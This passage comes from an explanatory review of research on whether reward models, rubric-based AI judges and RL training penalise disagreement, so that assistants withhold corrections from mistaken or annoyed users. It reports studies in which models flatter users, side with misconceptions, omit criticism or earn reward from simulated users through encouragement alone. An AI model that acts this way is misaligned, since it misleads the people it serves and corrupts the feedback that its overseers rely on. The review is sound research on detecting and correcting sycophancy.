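Their results are also somewhat encouraging. On a difficult test of whether reward models can pick the factually correct reply when style favours the incorrect one, the larger model was right 69.7% of the time. Eight conventional reward models, some of them much larger, scored between 42% and 63%. Users who notice a mistake often point it out, which may train a reward model to favour accurate replies. The test doesn't include displeased users who are mistaken, so it doesn't measure whether their complaints trained the model to favour replies that avoid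 correcting them.

A check for sound corrections would be harder to build than the one for refusals. Judging whether a refusal was justified mostly requires looking at the request, but judging whether an angry user was wrong requires knowing the answer to the disputed question. The model doing the checking would also have to avoid being swayed by the user's certainty.

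## Do reward models copy their raters or add a penalty of their own?

Reward models can both copy their raters' penalties and add their own, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to any penalty for disagreement. In theory, a reward model with unlimited data and flexibility would reproduce its raters' average penalty exactly. Real reward models depart from people's choices on some features of a reply, such as jargon and length. Four reward models favoured flattering replies about as often as people did, and flattery is the closest feature to disagreement that researchers have isolated.

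To tell whether reward models copy their raters or add a penalty of their own, researchers can have people and reward models judge the same pairs of replies. Two studies have done this, but neither used pairs that differed only in whether the disagreement had been deleted.

### The misconceptions test

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. In each prompt, the user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. There were three kinds of reply:

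- an agreeing reply, which was a persuasive paragraph defending the misconception
- a bare correction, which was a single line such as "That seems wrong to me."
- an explained correction, which was a paragraph refuting the misconception.

Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Explained corrections usually scored above the agreeing reply, but at the hardest level they scored below it for 15 of the 33 misconceptions (45%).

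The 95% figure is weak evidence about disagreement, because a reward model that merely favoured informative replies would also score a paragraph above a one-line dismissal. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison between two paragraphs, but the agreeing replies had been selected for high scores. To make them convincing, the researchers had a language model write 4,096 agreeing replies for each misconception and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 4,096 replies is about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. Claude 2's reward model probably favoured many of the same features as the other model, so it was comparing an ordinary correction with an unusually high-scoring agreeing reply.

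Crowdworkers also compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections, casting five votes on each of the 266 pairs. They didn't judge the bare corrections. They tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model's choices followed the same pattern, as one would expect if it had learned from people with similar weaknesses.

But the crowdworkers may have made mistakes for reasons other than a preference for agreement. They were judging replies to somebody else's belief and were told not to look anything up, so a persuasive falsehood may have fooled them. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, such as the claim that processed food has made human diets worse. And Anthropic trained the reward model on helpfulness judgements from people other than these crowdworkers and harmlessness judgements from AI, so even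 if it copied its raters perfectly, it would not be copying only humans.

Another part of the experiment suggests that lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of the reward model's errors. Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of 4,096 replies from a language model instructed to defend the misconception. At the hardest level, about 75% of its choices failed to refute the misconception. A selector that picked a truthful reply whenever there was one would have failed about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful reply was available but the reward model scored another reply higher.

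The reward model did somewhat better at picking truthful replies when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for a purely factual assessment. Its weights were the same, so it must already have been able to recognise some of the truthful replies it had passed over. It had presumably learned to favour accuracy less when the user hadn't asked for it, but the experiment can't show whether it learned this from its raters.

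### Flattery and four other features

Bharadwaj and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. Their flattery pairs were one of five sets, each with 100 pairs of replies, and the two replies in a pair differ in one feature. People judged every pair, as did four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data. The table shows how often the reply with more of the feature won.

| Feature | People | Reward models |
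|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | 61% |
| Structure, such as lists | about 90% | 90% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly less than people |

Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. This is good evidence that reward models can favour features that people, on the whole, mildly dislike. But the average obscures the most relevant result here, which is that the four reward models chose flattery no more often than people did.

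The flattery result is imprecise because there are only 85 usable pairs. Human raters chose flattery in 50% of them, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so a reward model that chose it 60% of the time could appear to match the raters. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the difference between 50% and 60% is 0.4, which is larger than any rater penalty for warranted disagreement estimated from the preference-data audit.

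The overall shares could also match while people and models preferred flattery in different pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. This mismatch isn't much evidence of a fault, because the human voters were so divided that there was little shared judgement for a reward model to copy.

These four reward models also don't represent all others. Part of their training data came from OffsetBias, a dataset built to reduce known biases in models that judge text, and this may have reduced any bias toward flattery. In tests by Fein and colleagues, newer Skywork models were also less likely than other developers' reward models to favour answers that agreed with mistaken users.

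The biggest limitation for studying disagreement is that the rewriting added and removed flattery instead. If a reply explained why modern art isn't lazy, both versions could keep that explanation, with a compliment in only one of them. People and reward models could give the compliment the same bonus and still differ in whether they prefer a reply with the explanation or one without it.

### When would a reward model copy its raters exactly?

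Shapira and colleagues answer this with two theorems about mixed pairs, which contain one reply that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects them. Let p be the probability that raters choose the agreeing reply in a given pair. The theorems relate two averages for a prompt x:

B(x) = average of log(p / (1 − p)) over the mixed pairs

Δ(x) = average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies

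B measures the raters' bias towards agreement, and Δ measures the reward model's. Theorem 4 assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any score to any reply, and raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Under those conditions, Δ is positive if and only if B is positive.

The expected training loss on each pair is the unpredictability of the raters' choice plus a term for the distance between the model's predicted probability and the raters' real one. That term is zero only when the two probabilities match. Since the raters' choices fit the formula, some set of scores makes the probabilities match on every pair, so training to the minimum must produce such a set. The difference between the two scores in each mixed pair is then exactly log(p / (1 − p)), and averaging over these pairs gives Δ = B.

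The same argument works for any division of the replies into two groups. If one group omits a disagreement and the other states it, the argument shows that an ideal reward model penalises disagreement exactly as much as its raters do. If a reward model penalises it more, one of the assumptions must be false.

B averages log-odds, which can behave differently from averaging votes. Suppose a user is wrong about a medicine, and raters compare one correction with ten replies that agree with the user.

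| Agreeing replies | Chance of beating the correction | Score relative to the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that are warm and plausible | 60% | +0.41 |
| One that recommends a dangerous dose | 1% | −4.60 |

Raters choose the agreeing reply 54% of the time on average. But B is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09, so the ideal reward model scores agreeing replies slightly lower on average than the correction. The terrible reply's −4.60 outweighs the other nine replies' 0.41 each. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing replies can score lower on average no matter how often raters favour agreement, as long as raters sometimes favour the correction.

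But a negative average doesn't guarantee a candid assistant. If the policy starts equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, the ideal training formula with β = 1 raises the chance of agreement to about 57%, because training makes the dangerous reply less likely and the nine plausible ones more likely. The sign of Δ determines the direction of change only when training is very weak.

Theorem 5 covers raters whose choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Let ε be the average gap between the raters' probabilities and the model's on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then:

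Δ(x) ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

The divisor is there because a small error in a percentage changes the log-odds more near 0% or 100%. Moving from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by 0.04, while moving from 98% to 99% changes them by 0.70.

The guarantee is weak for biases as small as those found in human preference data, because it applies only if the reward model is very accurate. If B = 0.3 and probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, then δ(1 − δ) = 0.09, and the theorem ensures that the reward model shares the raters' bias only if its predictions are off by less than 2.7 percentage points on average.

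The reasoning behind Theorem 5 also works in the other direction, so Δ can exceed B by at most the same amount. With an average error of five points, that amount is 0.05 / 0.09 ≈ 0.56, nearly twice the raters' bias in this example. A reward model can therefore predict choices quite well and still add a substantial penalty of its own. The proof doesn't use the assumption that the model is the best possible fit, so the limit also applies to real reward models.

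Imperfect fit to the raters' preferences can shift a reward model towards correction as well as towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which raters tend to prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, a cycle that no set of scores can represent. B is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting reward model leans slightly towards correction, with Δ = −0.07. Such circular preferences are presumably rare.

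The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. That follows for the ideal reward model but is not shown for real ones. The researchers scored replies with three real reward models but had no human votes on those replies, so the bias they found in the models could be larger or smaller than the raters' own.

### Moods the reward model can't see

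Even a faithful copy of the raters' average can hide what individual raters do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens when a rater's choices depend on their state at the time, such as stress. The reward model learns from a mixture:

overall probability = sum over states of (share of votes cast in that state × probability of the choice in that state)

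Suppose calm raters choose a reply that omits a disagreement in 40% of their votes, irritable raters choose it in 70% of theirs, and irritable raters cast 30% of all votes. The overall share is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 70% = 49%. Collecting more votes makes this estimate more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the 40% that calm raters would give. Averaging only cancels the effects of moods that shift votes in random directions, and irritability here consistently shifts them towards the omission.

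In the example, irritability raises the raters' penalty by 1.25, from −0.41 to 0.85. If nothing in the conversations reveals the raters' moods, the reward model can only learn a single penalty of about −0.04 and will show no displeasure effect. It can learn the difference only if irritable raters' conversations contain signs of irritation, as they might when the rater is also the user. So even if a reward model shows no displeasure effect, its raters may still judge replies differently when they are annoyed.

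Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. They also focus mainly on annotators under sustained strain, rather than users fed up with a chatbot.

### How a reward model could exceed its raters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest the most plausible way that reward models could add a penalty of their own. If raters sensibly favour agreement with users who are mostly right, the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. They don't test this, but simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be.

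Suppose users are right in 80% of the mixed pairs, and the reward model can detect agreement but not who is right.

| | Raters choose the agreeing reply | Raters' preference for agreement | Reward model's preference for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 75% | +1.10 | +0.71 |
| User is wrong | 35% | −0.62 | +0.71 |

Overall, raters choose the agreeing reply 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 35% = 67% of the time. The best single weight for agreement is therefore log(0.67 / 0.33) ≈ 0.71, and the reward model applies it to every user. As a result, the model favours agreement even when the user is wrong, although every rater favours the correction in that case.

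A reward model that could always tell who was right would learn both rows correctly, but real reward models can tell only some of the time. The added bias should therefore be largest where mistakes are hardest to detect. The misconceptions test fits this prediction, although the human voters also did worse on the hard cases. Fein and colleagues' results fit it too, since they found it difficult to use a reward model's activations to separate agreement with mistaken users from agreement with correct ones.

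A similar process could make a reward model penalise disagreement as well as reward agreement. In the preference-data audit, raters usually rejected replies that wrongly challenged a valid claim. If many of the disagreements in a dataset are unwarranted, removing a disagreement usually improves the reply, and the model may learn to prefer replies that don't disagree even when the user is wrong.

A displeasure effect could arise in the same way. People often get annoyed with an assistant because it has made a mistake. If that is the usual reason in the training data, raters will rightly prefer replies that give way to annoyed users, and a reward model could learn to score backing down higher when the user is annoyed. It would then also favour backing down to the borrower who is annoyed and wrong. This is speculation, since nobody seems to have measured how often annoyed users in preference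 data are right.

Jargon provides the best real example of this kind of learning. In 2,500 examples from the Skywork data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one reply contained jargon, that reply won 54% of the time. In pairs rewritten to isolate the jargon, people chose the reply with jargon 21% of the time and the reward models chose it 48% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon probably appears more often in replies that are better for other reasons, such as expertise. People could separate jargon from those other qualities when they saw it by itself, but the reward models seem to have learned to reward jargon itself. The comparison is imperfect because the people, questions and replies all differed.

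Research on other kinds of machine learning suggests this is a common problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review work in which image classifiers linked activities to men or women more strongly than their training data did. According to one study they cite, the size of such effects depends partly on how hard each of the two linked things is to recognise. This is a reason for concern about agreement, because it is often obvious from a reply's wording, while recognising a mistake requires knowledge of the subject.

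There is also direct evidence that a reward model's design affects what it learns from the same choices. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two types of reward model. An explicit one adds a small scoring layer to a language model. An implicit one scores a reply by how much more probable the reply has become since training began. The researchers trained both types from the same language models, on the same preference data and with the same loss.

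The implicit models relied more on the exact words of a reply. They usually did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the replies, although they did as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code. The raters can't explain this difference, because both types learned from the same choices. The experiment didn't involve disagreement, but a model that depends heavily on wording seems especially likely to learn to reward phrases such as "you're right" and penalise phrases such as "that's a mistake".

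Fein and colleagues' three Skywork models shared a training procedure but differed in how often they sided with mistaken users, so at least some of that difference must come from the underlying language models rather than the raters.

### Does retraining reveal the source?

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the unwanted preferences. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither reply had a given feature, such as vagueness, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing reply. Further training the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples per feature reduced the average mismatch with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed the models' RewardBench scores.

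The mismatch fell by 23 points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, but rose by 5 for structure. For flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, although the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −11 to +19 points, so the true effect could be in either direction. The retrained models also seemed to choose flattery less often, by about 8 points, which took them further below the human rate. The researchers describe this as overcorrection. The reward models did not favour flattery more than people did to begin with, so training them against it could only move them further from human choices.

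The reward models' preferences for vagueness and jargon were probably shortcuts that the original data had failed to discourage, since a modest number of examples could change them without harming the models' general performance. A preference that was essential to judging replies well would have been harder to remove without harming that performance.

But training a reward model to mark something down tends to lower its score whether the original preference came from the raters, a misleading correlation in the data or a quirk of the underlying language model. The separate comparison with human votes, not the success of the retraining, shows that the reward models favoured jargon more than people did.

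The method would also need to change before it could be applied to disagreement, because training on pairs in which silence always loses would teach a reward model to favour any disagreement, even with users who are right. A better experiment would leave the raters' choices unaltered and vary only how often the users in the training data are right. If the reward model's penalty for warranted disagreement grew as the share of correct users rose, while raters' judgements of the same test pairs stayed the same, the extra penalty would come from the model and not the raters.

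## Do AI judges with written criteria mark disagreement down?

AI judges can mark disagreement down, depending on their written criteria. Criteria that value supportiveness or social harmony make a trained model more likely to agree, while criteria that value objectivity can make it less likely to. Judges with no criteria choose flattery far more often than people do. No published test appears to have varied how displeased the user is.

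An AI judge could be a separate source of the penalty because developers can train a model directly on its scores, without having people choose between replies or training a reward model on those choices. Human preferences may still influence the judge's scores, since companies train general language models partly on human ratings.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model in this way. For each prompt the model wrote eight replies, and a judge gave each one a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The training method, GRPO, compares each reply with the rest of its group:

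advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the average score cancels any effect that is the same for all eight replies, so if a judge marked every reply to an annoyed user one point lower, that deduction would not affect training.

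When replies differ in nothing else that affects their scores, dividing by the standard deviation makes a small penalty for disagreement train the model as strongly as a large one. Suppose four replies to the borrower contain the warning and score 3, while four leave it out and score 4. The advantages are −1 and +1, and they would be the same if the scores were 1 and 5. But a penalty too small to change a whole-number score has no effect.

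### Judges without criteria

Bharadwaj and colleagues showed their pairs of flattering and plain replies to three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges chose the flattering reply about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the bonus for flattery was roughly 1.1 to 1.7 for the judges and about zero for people. With around 100 pairs, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

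The judges' prompt contained no criteria, only a question about which response was better and the option of a tie, so the preference reflects the judges' default standard for a good reply. The flattery wasn't extreme, since the instructions for writing it included a warning against exaggeration. GPT-4o wrote both versions of each reply, so a judge's preference for that model's style can't explain the result.

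The four reward models in the same study chose flattery slightly less often than people did. A developer who replaced one of them with an AI judge could have introduced a bias that the reward model didn't have. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. As with the reward models, the pairs test the effect of adding flattery rather than removing disagreement.

### Turning values into criteria

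Developers usually give a judge some criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria can discourage correction. They began with 3,602 values and groups of values from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations with AI. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each was to produce sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. It rated 2,072 as moderate risk or higher, including ordinary ones such as helpfulness and thoroughness.

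The researchers took 200 of these values and asked the same model to imagine a judge who strongly prioritised each one. In 20 test scenarios, the model predicted whether that judge would prefer a sycophantic reply or an appropriate one. On average, it chose the sycophantic reply 80% of the time. This is weak evidence about real judges, because the prompt explained how the value might lead to sycophancy and mentioned that one reply in each pair was sycophantic. The researchers used this step mainly to find values worth testing, and picked 20 varied ones from the top of the list.

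Claude Opus then wrote two sets of criteria for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony described the best responses as those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The opposite criteria favoured factual corrections even when they caused friction.

The responsiveness criteria come closest to penalising a reply for stating a disagreement rather than omitting it. They favour replies that do exactly what the user asked, without caveats or unsolicited corrections. The borrower asked about interest rates, so a warning about the whole plan is an unsolicited correction. A judge that followed these criteria should prefer the list of lenders without the warning.

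### What training on the criteria did

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, separately under each of the 40 sets of criteria, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and drew on 30,823 prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They ignored the human votes in those datasets, so any difference between the runs came from the criteria.

They then gave each trained model 3,328 test messages and measured how often it failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. The rate averaged 39.88% when the judge's criteria emphasised the value and 36.93% when they suppressed it. It was 37.89% with a judge that was given no particular value to promote. About two-thirds of the 2.95-point gap therefore came from emphasising the value, which raised the rate, and the rest came from suppressing it, which lowered the rate.

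The gap was positive for all 20 values. If each gap had been equally likely to go either way, that would happen about once in a million experiments. The sizes of individual gaps are less certain, because each set of criteria had only one training run and each rate has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The five largest gaps were:

| Value | What the emphasised criteria mark down | Gap in points |
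|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | Challenging the user's position or highlighting limitations | 6.0 |
| Narrative integrity | Questioning the user's account or offering other interpretations | 4.7 |
| Social harmony | Creating disagreement or putting being right first | 4.0 |
| Responsiveness | Redirecting, refusing or adding unnecessary qualifications | 3.7 |
| User compliance | Questioning assumptions or correcting claims | 3.7 |

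These effects are surprisingly small, given that the judge is supposed to mark down any reply that corrects the user under the criteria for user compliance. The short training run is probably part of the reason. The average gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. A longer run might well have produced a larger gap, so the final figure doesn't measure the strength of the judge's preference.

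The experiment also made the problem easier to find than it would be in practice. The researchers chose risky values, and each set of criteria promoted one value and almost nothing else, whereas a developer would normally ask for accuracy as well. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, emphasising self-expression or context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations, intellectual objectivity, data responsibility or clinical precision reduced it.

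The random values show that using an AI judge doesn't inevitably produce the penalty. The criteria for intellectual objectivity favour replies that correct factual errors directly, and the judge apparently applied them. But the measure of inappropriate agreement counts both silence and open endorsement, so a model trained for social harmony may have learned to leave out corrections, to praise mistaken claims, or both.

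### When the guiding document discourages sycophancy

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of whether criteria that explicitly discourage sycophancy solve the problem. Its judges read all of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long document that describes how the model should behave and discourages sycophancy.

The researchers tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. In the sycophancy task, a user shared a poem or a mathematical solution and said they liked or disliked it. The researchers generated five replies to each prompt, each giving the work a different rating from 1 to 5. Each model then judged the replies using the constitution, picking the best one, then the best of those remaining, until it had ranked them all.

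To find out what the judge was favouring, the researchers had the same model score each reply on 89 behaviours drawn from the constitution. They then fitted a weight β to each behaviour's score φ:

r(x,y) = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₈₉φ₈₉

The method extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. A positive weight means the judge tends to rank a reply higher if it shows more of that behaviour, other scores being equal.

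The researchers first measured sycophancy by looking for features such as praise, but praise can be deserved. Their revised score compares the model's reply with one from a fresh copy, which answers the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The score measures how much closer the original reply is to what the user wants to hear. For example, if the user dislikes a solution, and the original reply rates it 3 where the fresh reply rates it 5, the original has shifted towards the user's view.

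The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. So Gemma, one of the three judges, favoured replies that leaned towards the user's opinion, although it had been given a document discouraging this. Its input included the user's opinion when it ranked the replies, which may have influenced its assessment of the poem or solution.

I would not rely much on the exact size of Gemma's preference, because the method estimated 89 weights at once from 800 rankings and some of the behaviours overlap.

 

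The researchers then changed the reward by subtracting a penalty:

new reward = old reward − β × σ × (sycophancy + performative independence)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is the usual spread of the old reward. Performative independence means moving away from the user's opinion for show. It's important to penalise this too, because penalising only sycophancy could teach a model to contradict users for the sake of it.

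For each of 1,000 texts, the researchers selected the reply with the highest new reward and trained the model to imitate it. They then compared the trained model's ratings of the same work when the user liked it and when the user disliked it. The difference shrank substantially in all three models as the penalty grew. It also shrank for written arguments, which weren't in the training data. Some difference remained even under the strongest penalty, partly because the judge sometimes scored replies as less sycophantic than they were.

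Listing the behaviours separately thus made Gemma's preference visible and easy to reverse. A single overall score would have hidden it. But the experiment used ratings of creative and mathematical work and did not compare replies with and without a correction. The user's dislike was also directed at the work rather than the assistant, so when the user disliked a poem, the sycophantic reply was the harsher one.

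### What would the criteria do with a displeased user?

No direct test is available, so the answer has to be inferred from the wording of the criteria and from related experiments. The table below applies criteria from Bhattacharjee and colleagues to the two replies to the borrower, which are identical except for the warning, with the line about an irritating conversation added to the prompt. The predictions in the last column are inferences.

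| Criteria | What the annoyance changes | Likely displeasure effect |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy: validate feelings and avoid seeming cold or dismissive | There is now a feeling to acknowledge, and neither reply does so | Small, unless the warning seems dismissive |
| Customer focus: treat satisfaction as the main measure | The user is already dissatisfied, and a warning may make this worse | Positive |
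| User accessibility: avoid caveats that might confuse or frustrate | The user seems easier to frustrate | Positive |
| Factual accuracy, without rewarding emotional comfort | Nothing relevant | Near zero |

Empathy is the hardest case to predict. Both replies should lose marks for coldness because they ignore the user's irritation, but this shared loss doesn't affect the penalty. The penalty grows only if the judge thinks the warning makes the reply even colder. A judge could easily think so, since replies also lose marks for failing to acknowledge the user's perspective. But the criteria don't forbid corrections, and a reply that acknowledged the irritation and kept the warning could satisfy them fully.

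Training results on empathy are mixed. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* reports a preliminary experiment, with a single training run, in which the reward combined empathy with length and response quality. The model became more empathetic, slightly more sycophantic and less honest about its beliefs. Zhang and colleagues tested published models, including MINT-4B, which was trained with a third party's empathy scores. After that training, MINT-4B was about as likely as before, or slightly more likely, depending on the judge, to clear people who were in the wrong. A smaller MINT model showed a clearer increase.

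A user's displeasure may matter more if it comes after the reply. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an AI judge rated whole conversations under criteria that didn't mention agreement, and a model was trained on those ratings. When none of the simulated users wanted validation, the model's rate of endorsing people at fault stayed within three percentage points of where it started. The rate rose only when some of the users wanted validation. The ratings also had a correlation of 0.76 with the users' emotional reactions, so those reactions, rather than the criteria alone, seem to have produced the bias.

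By the same reasoning, a judge that reads "stop lecturing me" after a correction might mark the correction down, even under criteria that never mention agreement. This too is an inference, because the experiment gave its simulated users a hidden wish for validation rather than making them annoyed. The training environment came from *RLVER* (2025), which rewards a model according to a simulated user's emotions. *RLVER* notes that its more receptive simulated user might respond well to general encouragement even when a reply doesn't address the user's goal. A model can therefore earn reward from such a user through encouragement alone.

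But emotion in a prompt doesn't always make a language model more agreeable. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* also tested models on questions with sad, angry, happy or desperate lines added. Averaged over these emotions, honesty rose by 5 to 24 percentage points in all six versions of the models tested, and resistance to sycophancy improved slightly. Those models were answering questions rather than judging replies, but the result is a reason not to assume that an annoyed user would make a judge more lenient towards replies that don't voice disagreement.

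Criteria can also address the problem directly. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) gives judges a separate failing label for AI tutors that respond to emotional pressure with reassurance that validates a misconception or blurs its correction. Another failing label covers replies too vague to correct anything, which should catch many omissions. An empathetic tutor can still pass if it corrects the student.

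*FIGS* instead scores sycophancy and acknowledgement of feelings separately. On conversations held back for testing, its judge's agreement with human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for acknowledgement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People agreed with one another at about 0.6 on both, so an AI judge can apparently tell warmth from capitulation about as reliably as people can. But if a developer adds the two scores for training, a warm reply that omits the warning could still score higher than a cold one that includes it, so the weight on each score matters as much as the wording of the criteria.

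## Does the penalty explain why trained models withhold disagreement?

The penalty could explain part of this behaviour. Assistants often withhold criticism from users that they make elsewhere, and a disagreement penalty in the reward would make them withhold more. But models already tend to go along with users before any training on reward scores. No published study appears to have measured a disagreement penalty and then followed its effect on a trained assistant.

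### How much do assistants withhold?

Li and colleagues asked seven models to comment on "the narrator's actions" in 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Each model judged every post five times, under differently worded instructions, and its majority verdict counted as its independent view. The researchers then sent each model the same posts as if the user had written them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the blame out of its reply to the user in 27.7% of the cases where it had blamed the narrator. The figure was 40.6% for GPT-5 and 46.3% for Llama 3.3. The opposite change was rare. Llama blamed the user in 4.0% of the cases where it had cleared the narrator, so random variation between replies can't explain the pattern.

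These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions about the narrator asked for an opinion, while the user's message contained only the post. Some of the criticism may be missing because nobody asked for it.

The effect of mood is easier to interpret because the researchers sent the same post with and without a background note that the user had been feeling a certain way, such as angry. All seven moods increased the share of critical judgements that the models withheld. On average, loneliness had the largest effect, followed by distress, and joy had the smallest.

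| User's recent mood | Average rise in withheld criticism, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lonely | 12.9 |
| Distressed | 10.3 |
| Angry, sad, content or optimistic | between 7.8 and 10.3 |
| Joyful | 7.8 |

Anger added at most 2.5 points more than joy. Much of the effect may come from mentioning any feeling at all, but the experiment included no neutral personal remark to test this. The effect was larger for some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, where every mood raised the rate by at least 17 points.

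Anger had its largest effect on a second set of 400 posts, which stated unpopular opinions. GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 of them. On those posts, a note that the user was angry made it 63.2 percentage points more likely to reply without taking a stance, a change of roughly 24 replies. Distress raised the rate by 57.9 points, or about 22 replies.

In these conversations, the models mostly avoided the question instead of endorsing the user's view. Gemini often restated the opinion and called the issue complex, DeepSeek turned to the user's feelings, and GPT-5 sometimes asked a question that changed the subject. But the user's anger wasn't directed at the assistant.

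Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a comparison closer to displeasure with the assistant. Across 14 models, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% when the signals were mixed and 14.0% when the user seemed open. This fits a reward that penalises disagreement more when the user doesn't want it. However, the three groups of messages made different claims, and the measure doesn't separate staying silent from other forms of inappropriate agreement.

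In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to user challenges that ranged from mild ("I don't think that's quite right") to strong ("That's completely false"). The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18% and dropped it in 15%. About a third of replies included an apology. The models kept their claim in 58.7% of those replies and 68.1% of the others. In one reply, a model told the user that they were right, repeated that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and apologised for the error.

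Stronger challenges raised the apology rate from 22.5% to 42.4% without a corresponding rise in changed claims. This is mild evidence against a large effect of user displeasure on what models claim. However, these models had already stated their view, and it may be easier to leave a disagreement out of a first reply than to retract it later. Models also varied widely around the average. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while the much smaller DeepSeek 7B did so in 40%.

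### How a penalty becomes a habit

Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the exact effect of a reward on any behaviour, under ideal training. Let g equal 1 when a reply omits the disagreement and 0 when it states it. The average of g is then the omission rate, and their Theorem 1 becomes:

omission rate after training − omission rate before = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

The training formula given earlier multiplies each reply's probability by e^(β·r) and divides by Z, the average of e^(β·r) over the replies that the model would write before training. The new omission rate is therefore the average of g·e^(β·r) over those replies, divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate leaves Cov/Z, where Cov is the covariance of g and e^(β·r) over the same replies. Cov is positive when omission tends to go with a high value of e^(β·r).

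Suppose a model omits its disagreement with the borrower 40% of the time, and the penalty is 0.7. Only the difference in scores matters, so let every silent reply score 0.7 and every candid one 0. With β = 1, training gives silent replies a weight of e^0.7 ≈ 2.014 and candid ones a weight of 1:

Z = 0.4 × 2.014 + 0.6 × 1 ≈ 1.406

new omission rate = (0.4 × 2.014) / 1.406 ≈ 57%

The next table repeats the calculation for the two invented penalties used earlier, −0.2 for a calm user and 0.7 for a displeased one.

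| User | Penalty | Omission before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | −0.2 | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Displeased | 0.7 | 40% | 57% | 84% |

The model treated both users alike before training, so the reward alone produced the difference.

The effect also depends on how often the model omits the disagreement to begin with. If it starts at 2%, a penalty of 0.7 raises the rate only to 4% with β = 1. If it starts at 98%, a reward that favours disagreement by 0.2 lowers the rate only to 96% with β = 3. An assistant can therefore withhold nearly all its disagreement even when its reward model scores disagreement higher, so the behaviour alone is not enough to infer a penalty.

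When training is very weak, the change in omission is roughly β times the covariance between omission and the score, so only average scores matter (Theorem 2). Stronger training can make replies with a lower average score more common, as the earlier medicine example showed, and a few exceptionally high scores can have the same effect. Suppose candid replies score 0, while 90% of silent replies score −0.5 and 10% score 3. Silent replies score 0.15 lower on average, but training with β = 1 still raises omission from 40% to 63%, because the high-scoring silent replies become much more common.

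Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule but uses a reply's rank instead of its score (Theorem 3). In the earlier best-of-four example, the chosen reply would include the warning one time in sixteen, whether the score gap was 0.01 or 5. A tiny but consistent penalty can therefore have a large effect with this method.

### Correcting the reward

If the reward causes the problem, a developer can subtract something from the score of each reply that shows the unwanted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing agreement with a mistaken user, and call it an agreement penalty. The same mathematics applies to omission:

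corrected score = r − λ·g

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

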